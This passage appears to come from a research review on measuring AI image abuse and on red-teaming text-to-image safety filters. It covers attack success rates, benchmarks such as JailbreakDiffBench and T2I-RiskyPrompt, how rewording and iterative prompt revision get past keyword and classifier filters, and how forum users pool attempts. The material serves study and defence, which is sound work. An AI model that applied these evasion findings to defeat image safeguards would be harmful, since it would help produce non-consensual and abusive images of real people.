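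Almost every study lacks data from private groups and providers' logs, so totals are too low. This gap probably also makes filters seem to adapt faster than they do, since the methods people keep to themselves may last longest. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, researchers explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no usable numbers, so the study covers only six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's content. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues expect that even Civitai's users generated many more images than they posted.

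Deletion lowers totals too, and if moderators remove the worst material first, what remains looks milder. Moderators have also had longer to find old models than new ones, so a count of what is still online may make growth look faster than it was. Wang and colleagues could include models that Civitai had removed, but only because an archive had kept them.

Keyword searches miss models whose uploaders disguise their purpose, and they can also return harmless ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports over 29,000 search results on two hubs for terms often associated with abusive images, but some of the terms are ordinary words, and the paper warns that a term in a model's name is not a clear sign of its purpose. A search for suspicious words also can't show how common harmful models are on a hub. Wang and colleagues classified 83% of the image models they found as harmful, but they had searched for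 words taken from the hubs' lists of prohibited content.

Download counts can overstate or understate use, and hubs may count different things. The models in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 8,801 downloads each, but the average was under three on one hub and 23,023 on the archive. The archive accounts for about nine tenths of the downloads in the study, although every model found there came from somewhere else. Its totals may be carried over from other sites, and some might include pictures generated as well as files downloaded. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how many people have these models.

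Treating adult images as a stand-in for non-consensual ones overstates the abuse. Of the roughly 2,300 bounties for adult content that Ghosh and colleagues studied, only 24, about 1%, were identified as requests to depict real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* uses a model's popularity for adult content as a proxy for its use in making non-consensual images. This proxy is reasonable for guessing which models abusers prefer, but it can't show how many abusive images they made.

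The label "adult" is itself uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's ratings with those of OpenAI's moderation tool and found that the two agreed on 77% of the bounties with images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. It rose to 0.63 when the team treated Civitai's R rating as safe for work. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where adult content begins, and the amount a study finds can vary noticeably depending on which system it uses.

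Finally, Civitai's figures probably overstate the general demand for explicit images, and data from one period can be as unrepresentative as data from one site. In November 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse* measured how often Reddit users discussed xAI's video generator. The generator's share of adult discussion was only 0.58 times its share of other discussion, compared with 1.39 times for a leading open-weight model. Within weeks, X users were getting sexualised pictures from Grok on an enormous scale. There had been little sign of this in the Reddit data, perhaps because the abuse depended on a photo-editing feature that X had not yet launched.

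### Correcting a count of models

Researchers can correct for some errors if they know how often their software makes them. Wang and colleagues' classifier flagged 23,947 models as made for a prohibited or restricted use. Two experts labelled a random sample of 500 models for comparison. Of the classifier's positive answers, 88.19% were right (precision), and it gave 93.72% of the positive answers it should have given (recall).

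If these rates applied to the whole collection, about 21,119 of the flagged models would belong there (23,947 × 0.8819). Those would be 93.72% of the true total, so the corrected count would be:

23,947 × 0.8819 ÷ 0.9372 ≈ 22,500

This result is only 6% below the published figure, but it illustrates the method and is not a better estimate. In a sample of 500, chance alone could move the precision by about three percentage points either way, which would change the result by around 800 models.

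A larger problem is that the classifier could give one model several labels, such as violence and copyright infringement, and the rates probably describe labels instead of models. Wang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 90%. If all three rates described a single yes-or-no decision about each model, the classifier would have flagged about 56% of the models it examined, but it flagged 83%. A model with one wrong label and one right one still belongs in the total, and 14,921 of the models had labels from more than one subcategory, so the formula may remove too many models.

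The recall figure also covers only models that reached the classifier. An earlier step that selected text-to-image models missed about a tenth of them. If the missed models were harmful as often as the others, including them would raise the estimate from 22,500, which is below the published figure, to about 25,000, which is above it. No one can calculate the recall for models that the 99 search terms never found. Wang and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound.

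The total is a lower bound on the number of listings, not the number of different models, because the team counted versions and copies separately. Excluding the 9,760 known copies would reduce it to 14,187, but could also leave out deleted models that survive only as copies.

The errors also vary by subject. The classifier sometimes mistook a warning against political manipulation, or a copyright disclaimer, for evidence that a model was made for that purpose. It also missed real people whose names uploaders had disguised, so the count of 935 likeness models is probably too low. The count for political misinformation was only 20, so a few misread warnings could noticeably inflate it.

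### What providers publish

Companies that run hosted services have information missing from public traces, including the requests they refused, but they publish very little of it. In one exception, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of five American politicians in the month before the 2024 election. Few of those refusals are likely to have appeared on a forum. But the number doesn't show how many people made the requests, how many of the requests were harmless jokes, or how many similar ones got through.

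Counts of reports of suspected child abuse material are the most regular figures available, because US law requires online services to send these reports to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. The page doesn't give the total number of requests or the number of blocked images. OpenAI says elsewhere that it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content. More abuse, more users or better detection could each have caused the increase.

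Figures from xAI are harder still to interpret. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas wrote that the company had sent NCMEC more than 127,000 reports so far that year (Fernández, 2026). Three months later, the company's lawsuit against a Grok user listed 73,604 reports and 52,222 suspended accounts for 2026, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). A running total can't fall, so the two figures must count different things. Resubmitted reports may explain part of the gap. NCMEC had complained that xAI's reports lacked details, and by January 10 the company had sent fuller versions for 28,255 users.

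People can badly misread such numbers, as they did with Amazon's reports. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and news coverage described a flood of AI-made abuse images. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that Amazon had found the material while scanning data for training its models. Amazon said none of it was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the public and lawmakers had misunderstood the figure for six months. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag even weak matches, so many of its reports may not have concerned abuse material.

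NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole of 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million, none with information that investigators could act on. The rest included:

- more than 145,000 about users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without prompts
- more than 133,000 that didn't make clear how anyone had used AI
- more than 30,000 about attempts to create abuse material with uploaded images and prompts
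- more than 7,000 about users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material.

Therefore, only about one report in 200 clearly concerned someone who had made or possessed such material, although some of the unclear reports may have as well. The last two figures also cannot show how often attempts succeed, because someone who possesses an image may have got it from another person or made it with an open-weight model.

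Figures on account enforcement have similar problems. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that the company records warnings as suspensions. The suspension figure therefore overstates the number of people shut out of ChatGPT.

The quality of reports to NCMEC has improved. In April 2026 Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including xAI and Amazon. The Record quotes NCMEC's complaint that many big firms publicise how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, NCMEC later said that all the companies had significantly improved their reporting. Better reports help police find offenders, but they don't show what share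 of attempts a safeguard stops.

### What researchers cannot examine

Researchers leave some gaps on purpose. Ghosh and colleagues had only one person review graphic material so that fewer people would have to see it, which meant no second person checked the labels. They briefed the annotator beforehand and allowed them to stop at any time, and they recommend that future studies also offer psychological support.

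AI safeguards also limited the research. They prevented the language models that sorted the bounties from processing the most explicit pictures, so the team gave the models only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai had rated as adult. The models would have missed a request that identified a real woman only through her photo, so the count of 24 explicit deepfake requests is probably too low.

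Studying these images can also intrude further on the people in them. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they sent OpenAI links to pictures that may show real people without their consent, and suggest that later studies run models on the researchers' own computers. Their published dataset contains no personally identifiable information. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues replaced usernames with codes and release their data only on request. *Video Deepfake Abuse* withholds the names of the adult forums and the archive it searched. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results harder for others to check.

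Reporting abusive material to a platform can protect the person depicted, but it also removes evidence. Once Reddit had deleted the posts WIRED flagged, outsiders had to rely on the magazine's account of them. Reports don't always work, though. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a finding by 404 Media that a large hub left some models of real people online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

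The law that rules out red-teaming with sexual images of children also stops researchers from collecting suspected images to check what they show, so they depend on descriptions, tags and official reports. The most serious category of abuse is therefore the least studied. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. So large a percentage implies a very small starting number, and it measures how many videos the charity found rather than how many people made. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to score their test images for harmfulness and had human experts check the model, but they left sexual images of minors out of that check, so the model's scores for those images remain unchecked.

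## How academic red-teaming tests image safeguards

Forum posts show that some wordings get past a filter, but almost never how many failed first. Researchers who send the requests themselves can count the failures. They usually report the result as one percentage, which depends heavily on what they send and what they count, so two careful tests of the same generator can produce very different results.

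### The standard experiment

Most tests have five parts. Researchers take a fixed list of prohibited requests and choose a target system, which may be a bare image model or one with filters around it. They pick a method of altering the requests to make the safeguards less likely to stop them, and set how many tries each request gets. Finally, a person or another AI model judges whether each picture is prohibited.

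In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) ran a typical red-teaming test. They sent 400 requests on subjects such as violence, nudity, hate and disinformation to seven open-weight models, using five published methods of altering prompts. Each model had the same input filter and output filter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, judged the resulting pictures, and human reviewers checked the ones it classified as harmful.

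The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a team tries each of ten requests five times, for a total of 50 attempts. Six attempts, from four of the requests, produce a prohibited picture. Only three of those pictures, from two requests, show what the team requested. The other three are prohibited for an unrelated reason, such as nudity in response to a request for gore.

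| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt that gives a prohibited picture | 6 ÷ 50 | 12% |
| Any request that works at least once in five tries | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Any attempt whose prohibited picture also matches the request | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% |
| Any request that gives a matching picture at least once | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

All four rates describe the same 50 attempts. The second is higher than the first because it counts a request as successful if any of its five attempts works. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of working, the second rate would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. It is 40% in the example because some requests worked twice and others never did. Real requests also vary in difficulty, so there is no reliable way to convert one kind of rate into the other.

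An attack success rate also doesn't measure how often a filter blocks harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would get the best possible score, zero. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues gave prompt filters 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 prohibited ones, including 2,000 that attackers' software had already altered. GPT-4o caught 91% of the prohibited prompts but also blocked 55% of the harmless ones. A smaller version of GPT-4o caught 84% and wrongly blocked 14%. A simple word list blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts but caught only 16% of the prohibited ones. No provider could sell a generator that refused half of all harmless requests, so the strictest filter in a test may be impractical.

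### What access the methods need

Some methods of altering prompts use the model's internals, so an attacker needs its weights or those of a similar model. Others need only repeated queries, which a hosted service allows until it limits or bans the account. The easiest methods use plain-language prompts, which anyone can write or ask a chatbot to write.

In the test by Jin and colleagues, attack methods that need access to model internals were no more successful than those that don't. The two that do succeeded on 0.5% to 5.25% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 1.75% to 8.25% for the other three. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* adds that direct attacks on models are "nearly impossible" in practice. Anyone who has the weights can usually switch the filter off, so a real user would have little reason to use methods that need model internals.

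*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that people can still defeat current filters by rewording their requests in ordinary language.

### How the list of requests affects the result

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, contains 6,432 prompts selected from an initial 12,251. The researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts to make their meaning clearer, then tried them on two image models and threw out any that failed to produce the intended kind of picture.

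The team therefore selected prompts that succeeded in producing risky pictures. This makes the test demanding, because a model can't score well just by misunderstanding a muddled request, but it also raises the rate of risky pictures. When the team ran several prompt collections through the same eight open-weight models, its own prompts produced risky pictures 74% of the time, compared with 32% for I2P, an older and widely used set, so the choice of prompts alone more than doubled the apparent danger.

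For their main results, Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if their judge flagged either one. They call the share of successful prompts the risk ratio. With no filters, the eight models averaged between 0.77 and 0.92, and the more capable ones tended to score higher. The team thinks models that follow complicated instructions well also follow harmful ones well. Several models had evidently received some training against pornography, but the team saw little sign of similar training on other subjects.

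The team then put filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and tried five methods of altering prompts on a sample of 700.

| Filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Risk ratio with unaltered prompts | Lowest and highest ratio under five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 to 0.52 |
| Image classifier for pornography | 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
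| General image classifier | 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.03 to 0.25 |

The keyword filter caught nearly every unaltered request but missed almost two thirds when the prompts were altered using the most effective method. It had an unusual advantage on the unaltered prompts because the team drew its word list from the benchmark itself, including every politician, company logo and cartoon character named there. A provider can't know which names its users will type, so a real word list would probably do worse on unaltered prompts and show a smaller drop.

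The 0.02 is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's result on the full set of 6,432 prompts, where the same filter and model gave a ratio of 0.119. For weapons and conflict, the full set gave 0.222, so a random sample of 50 prompts should have produced about 11 successes. The 50 prompts tested produced none, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.119 is the safer estimate of how the filter performs when nobody is trying to evade it.

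The method that did best against the keyword filter did worst against the text classifier, scoring 0.64 on the first and 0.23 on the second. Saying that a method "breaks" image safeguards therefore means little without saying which safeguard. Combining the filters helped a great deal, though the best method still got through on a quarter of the prompts. The other four got through on between 3% and 9%.

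### Getting past a filter without getting the picture

Jin and colleagues reported separately the share of altered prompts that passed both filters and the share that also produced a harmful picture. Two of their five methods got between 49.75% and 58.5% of prompts past the filters, but only 1.75% to 8.25% of prompts led to a harmful picture. Most of the altered prompts that passed had apparently lost whatever made the request harmful.

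In this test, half of the prompts got past the filters, but fewer than one in ten produced anything prohibited. The second figure is much closer to what a user would experience, as forum members learned by trial and error.

Even the lower number may be too high, because Jin and colleagues' formula for the attack success rate doesn't require the picture to match the original request, although their definition of a successful jailbreak does. With the same two methods, only 30% to 48% of the generated pictures matched the request. Requiring a match would probably lower the rate further, but the published figures don't show how many of the harmful pictures matched.

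Human review never lowered a success rate by more than half a percentage point, or two requests in 400, so GPT-4o rarely called a harmless picture harmful. But the reviewers could only lower the count, because a picture counted only if GPT-4o had also judged it harmful. Any harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed were therefore left out of the rates both before and after human review.

### Two hundred models from Hugging Face

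Most studies test a few well-known base models, but people can download thousands of modified ones. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face under three representative attacks. Earlier studies of model hubs had mostly counted and described such models rather than testing them experimentally.

Han and colleagues first examined how researchers usually decide that an attack has worked. Many rely on a detector, a program that flags unsafe pictures, and count every flagged picture as a success. The team found that this substantially overestimates the practical risk from downloaded models. One cause is semantic drift, in which the picture departs from the original request. Another is that the picture may have such obvious faults that it would be of little use to anyone. A detector can flag both kinds of picture. The team proposes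 a stricter measure, Advanced ASR, which counts a picture only if it is unsafe, has the intended meaning and looks plausible.

This does not conflict with the small corrections that human reviewers made for Jin and colleagues, because the two teams checked different things. The reviewers decided whether a picture was harmful, not whether it was what the attacker had wanted. Even if a judge is almost always right about harm, the success rate can still include many pictures that no attacker would keep.

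Detectors also miss prohibited pictures. When Jin and colleagues tested detectors on the same 5,439 prohibited pictures, GPT-4o recognised 86%, a popular research classifier called Q16 recognised 41%, and OpenAI's moderation tool recognised 4%. A study that used OpenAI's moderation tool to identify unsafe pictures would make almost any generator look safe. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which examines how training data leads to unsafe pictures, warns that its rates come from automatic classifiers. Han and colleagues show that overcounting is the larger problem in the setting they studied, but that may not be true of every detector.

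The stricter measure works well when someone wants one particular picture. A deepfake that doesn't resemble its target, or shows her with three hands, is much less useful to a harasser. The measure works less well for other harms. If a child asks for a picture of a party and gets a gory scene, the scene is upsetting even though it doesn't match the request. The measure could also make a poor model look safe, since a model that draws people badly will seldom produce a plausible picture. Zhang and colleagues found that risk tends to rise with ability, so weaker models may seem safer partly because they are less capable.

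By this measure, many of the modified models kept a meaningful degree of safety without a separate safeguard. A likely explanation is that limits in a base model's weights can survive retraining for an unrelated purpose. Someone who teaches a model to paint watercolours, for example, has no reason to teach it nudity as well. Han and colleagues conclude that not all downloaded models lose safety, and that those that do lose it to different degrees.

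Open-weight models can keep some safeguards after they leave the developer, contrary to a common assumption. This is consistent with the test by Wang and colleagues, in which even models advertised for restricted uses were only slightly more harmful overall than their base models.

Han and colleagues also found a group of high-risk models. Some were openly made for explicit images, so a moderator could have found them by reading their descriptions. Others looked harmless, and the team discovered their behaviour only through systematic testing. Labels were also unreliable on Civitai. To find such models, a hub has to run them, which the team managed to do for a couple of hundred. The team reported its high-risk cases to Hugging Face.

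These results describe the models available, not how people use them. If 190 out of 200 models were cautious but the other ten got most of the downloads, the typical user would have an unsafe model. A user dissatisfied with one model can also try another, or add an adapter trained on explicit pictures, and a test based on altered prompts wouldn't detect that. The study is good evidence against treating every modified model as dangerous, but it is much less reassuring about people who deliberately look for a dangerous one.

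### Test sets built from users' prompts

Academic researchers have often taken their test requests from online communities. I2P, the older set mentioned above, is an early example. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, describe it as real users' prompts from the first Stable Diffusion server on Discord. It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

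That server had no input filter, so its users, much like the people who posted prompts on Civitai, had nothing to evade. Brack and colleagues checked the I2P prompts against a list of 800 words that Midjourney banned and found that the list would have blocked 34% of them. It would have blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. Some of the prompts that passed contained simple misspellings and others used related words missing from the list, even though nobody had written them to get past it.

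I2P's labels have proved less useful than its prompts. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 prompts, the annotators judged 36.3% to be safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% to be copyright issues, which the original labels didn't cover. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. Some of the relabelled prompts may still be useful, since harmless wording sometimes produces an explicit picture, and I2P's creators had estimated how often each prompt did so. But a study that reports a result for I2P's "sexual" prompts may be testing many prompts that the annotators didn't consider sexual.

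Another early prompt set, from *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), has a more misleading history. Some of its prompts came from 4chan and some from Lexica, a searchable site of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. People using an image generator wrote the Lexica prompts, although the team found them by searching for 34 terms from OpenAI's content policy. The 4chan "prompts" came from ordinary posts written between June 2016 and July 2017, years before the public had such generators. Software selected 2,470 toxic sentences from these posts that had the grammar of a picture caption.

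These sentences therefore show how 4chan users talked, not what they asked image generators to make. They are also a doubtful test of safeguards, because when Jin and colleagues took the 500 most descriptive ones, their annotators judged 371 to be safe or irrelevant. The best-known result from Qu and colleagues, that 14.56% of the pictures from four models were unsafe, has a similar problem. It averages the results from three sets of potentially harmful prompts and a set of harmless captions the team included for comparison, so a different mixture would have given a different percentage.

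Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest, recruited people in its first round, from July to October 2023, to write prompts that seemed harmless but led to unsafe pictures. For each prompt, the site showed up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without revealing which model made each one. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. The round produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, and five trained reviewers checked each submission.

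In both the Nibbler contest and the 4chan challenge that began a few months later, people competed, saw their results at once and built on what had worked. But Nibbler's organisers offered places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, and they recruited largely through universities. Contestants weren't trying to humiliate a particular woman and didn't risk losing an account. The organisers also saved every attempt, including those that contestants didn't submit, so they have a record of failed attempts, which forums lack.

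Academic red-teaming then began to draw on prompts from online communities. Brack and colleagues submitted prompts from I2P, which originally came from Discord, to the Nibbler contest. After four rounds, the contest had collected 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them distinct, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). That study used 1,000 of them as examples for AI-assisted red-teaming, choosing equal numbers for each type of harm because sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones by eight to one. Jin and colleagues' final collection includes prompts from Civitai, and more than a quarter of its 3,750 prohibited prompts came from online platforms such as Discord and Reddit.

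Borrowed prompts are more realistic, but researchers still lose much of their context. A prompt copied from Reddit comes without the accompanying photo, the earlier refusals or the user's reason for wanting the picture. Most of these tests also start from text alone, so they would have missed the photo editing on X.

### Tests of newer generators

Test results for older image models don't transfer well to newer ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion with newer generators built on language models that handle both text and images. The newer generators tended to make more unsafe pictures from the same test prompts. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about capable models, and it means a low score from 2023 is no evidence about a product on sale today.

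*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of four current commercial generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2, xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash. The test covered misinformation, not sexual images. The team wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, and asked for each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, an official document or a phone alert.

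The study counted a picture as a success only if a language model gave it a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how fully it conveyed the false claim. Direct requests still succeeded 56% of the time with Nano Banana 2, 73% with Seedream, 77% with GPT-Image-2 and 89% with Grok. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 made many of these pictures even though, when asked, they identified every claim as false.

GPT-Image-2 produced fully convincing social media posts for 94% of the claims, but fully convincing documentary-style photographs for only 24%. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safeguards against fake photographs. A detailed claim may also be harder to express in a photograph than in a headline. In a test that requires a perfect score for meaning, failures caused by that difficulty would look like the effect of safeguards.

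The team then had software revise the requests for up to ten rounds, and success rose to between 96% and 98% for all four generators. Some of that increase may come from the extra tries. If each direct request to Nano Banana 2 had an independent 56% chance of success, four unaltered attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Attempts aren't independent, because some requests will fail however often a user repeats them, so better wording probably contributed too. A fair comparison would give direct requests the same number of tries.

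The 77% for GPT-Image-2 and the 1.09% in OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 measure different things. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its rules and reached the user. Ye and colleagues counted pictures that conveyed a false claim, whether or not the provider prohibits them. A fake newspaper page may be a hoax or a prop for a school play, and the generator receives the same request for both.

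## What threat models should assume about real users

An attack success rate also depends on the assumed attacker. In most papers on image safeguards, the attacker is in effect a program that works through a list of prohibited requests and gets many tries. The people who posted on 4chan, Reddit and X differ from it in ways that affect which safeguards are worth having.

Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, give the fullest account of what such people share with each other. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread about making sexual deepfakes, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about AI-made adult content, all from June to November 2025. They analysed the text and never viewed the images. The table compares the people in this study and the other field studies with the attacker in a typical test.

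| Point | Attacker in most tests | People in the field record |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Text prompts to one model or service, sometimes with its weights | Any service or download that works, often with a photo to edit |
| Skill | Can run or write attack software | Mostly little, plus a few experts who teach or make pictures for others |
| Effort | Many automated tries at a fixed list of requests | One plain request, or weeks of trying as a group |
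| Goal | Any picture that a judge rates as prohibited | A convincing picture of a chosen person, and sometimes praise or money |
| Person depicted | Nobody in particular, or someone famous | Often a private person whose photo the user has |
| Alone or together | Alone | Together, copying prompts, models and advice |

The field studies differ on how often users target private people. Most of the requests Cui and colleagues studied concerned people who were not famous, but on a different 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private individuals. Part of the gap arises because Medeiros and colleagues did not look at the photos attached to requests, and a short request with a photo may not name anyone.

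Six of the ten most prolific image makers in the study by Cui and colleagues opened threads with rules about what they would accept, and some makers refused celebrities altogether. Requests in those threads therefore reflect what makers were willing to do as well as what users wanted. This makes the true share of targets who are private individuals uncertain, but it is clearly large enough that a test without them leaves out a major part of the problem.

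Skill varied from forum to forum. On 4chan, people preferred tools they could run themselves. About 90% of reactions to a shared adapter were positive, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial "undressing" apps were negative. On the Reddit forums, those apps were a common topic, but technical tools were not. A researcher who studied only one of the two sites would misjudge how capable these users are.

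Laboratory tests and forum posts both show that word-based filters are weak. Rewording got many requests past the keyword filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, and forum users find such gaps by hand. In some recent tests, the attacker is also much more like a forum user. The attacker in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* writes in ordinary language and knows nothing about the model's internals.

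### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on attacking AI systems relies on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly, so software can use it to adjust an input step by step to fool the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers outside the laboratory seldom use gradients because they have easier ways to get what they want.

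Their main evidence comes from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The team looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the detector. Most used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and phishers had used some of these tricks for decades.

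A contest to fool phishing detectors shows why an attacker's effort is hard to measure. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven detectors. The two winners sent only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. They had partly been waiting to see how their rivals did, so the elapsed time overstates their effort. A contestant working alone finished by day 12 with 608 queries, and another team sent 9,982, apparently by automating the work. Counting queries would make the automated method seem to take the most effort, although it probably took the least human work.

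Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention cost, and only 20% included experiments on a real system. Real systems usually have several layers. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, first looks for automated behaviour, then for fake accounts and suspicious activity, and only then checks the content. A blocked spammer, like a blocked user of an image generator, usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

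The phishing evidence is limited because the team examined only pages that made the detector uncertain. The sample would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The evidence from image communities is more direct. Medeiros and colleagues sorted the resources people shared into categories including models, adapters, training photos, prompts and hardware advice. None of their categories was for software that uses gradients to attack filters. Training an adapter does involve computing gradients, but people do this to teach a model someone's face.

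Microsoft's red team reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), reporting that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. It also warns that an attack that works on a model alone may fail on the finished product, and that the best attacks on products often combine weaknesses in several parts.

### How much access attackers have

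Researchers may also assume that attackers can see and do more than they can. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked this by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry and comparing their answers with what six widely studied kinds of attack require.

All six of the attacks studied were possible against some respondents' systems. But only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which the most powerful attacks for fooling a model require. For attacks that require only submitting inputs, the figure was 34.6%.

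Research had also concentrated on a range of query limits that few companies used. About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 attack methods in the comparison needed.

These findings only partly apply to image generators. The respondents described their own systems, which were of many kinds and often handled quite small inputs. A public image generator is closer to the group with no limit, because anyone can send it a prompt and see the result, and users can pool their accounts. With an open-weight model, users have full access to the model itself. Papers on image safeguards are therefore usually realistic about access, but they tend to assume that users have more technical skill and less help from other people than they really do.

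In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, a talk on the survey, Grosse (2024) listed reasons that practitioners in an earlier study had given for not worrying about attacks that fool a model, including access controls and doubts that anyone would attack. A company can't rely on either if its image generator has already been the subject of a daily contest on 4chan.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that threat models describe the attacker's knowledge of each component separately. This suits image generators, since a user may know everything about an open-weight model and nothing about the hosting company's filter.

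### Why stronger attackers still belong in tests

Laboratory attacks can find a weakness before users do, and a defence tested only against weak attacks may look much better than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the classic demonstration. Some defences made gradients useless to attackers, so the standard attacks failed and the models appeared safe. The study developed attacks that worked around this and got past seven of nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference. A provider that tests a filter only with last month's forum prompts risks overestimating it in the same way.

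Strong attacks also help bound the worst case. If the best available attack fails, an attacker with fewer resources will probably fail too. This works only if the attack suits the safeguard, since an attack that beats a word list may do badly against another kind of filter.

The best argument for assuming strong attackers is that software can be shared. It takes an expert to invent an automated attack, but other people may only need to download it, and the image communities already turn complicated work into guides for beginners. The two guides Cui and colleagues found required no background in machine learning. The absence of automated attacks on forums in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about later years, particularly since Ye and colleagues have already used software to revise requests that commercial generators refused.

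Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research may assume an attacker who knows everything, but they object to applying that assumption when deciding what companies with limited budgets should do first. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), after testing AI systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They judged simple attacks more likely than the sophisticated ones in the literature, and just as hard to defend against. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded on their first try.

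*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) shows how the value of hardening a model depends on how often it is attacked. It compares an ordinary model, which it assumes every attack fools, with a hardened one that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when the loss of accuracy is smaller than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is right 95% of the time, with attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points (0.95 × 0.01) to be worthwhile.

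Releasing an abusive image does far more harm than wrongly refusing a harmless request. If it does 100 times as much, then in the same model, hardening the safeguard would be worth a loss of up to about 48 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody knows the right ratio, but a provider implicitly chooses one when it decides how many harmless requests its filter may block.

### How small chances add up

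Most threat models consider one attacker at a time, which can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is against a forum. Suppose each try has a probability of 0.001 of getting a prohibited picture past the safeguards. Someone who gives up after ten tries has about a 1% chance of success. If 100 people make ten tries each, the chance of at least one success is much higher:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

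With 500 people making 5,000 tries in total, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%, even though almost all of them fail. Once the successful member posts the prompt, the others can copy it.

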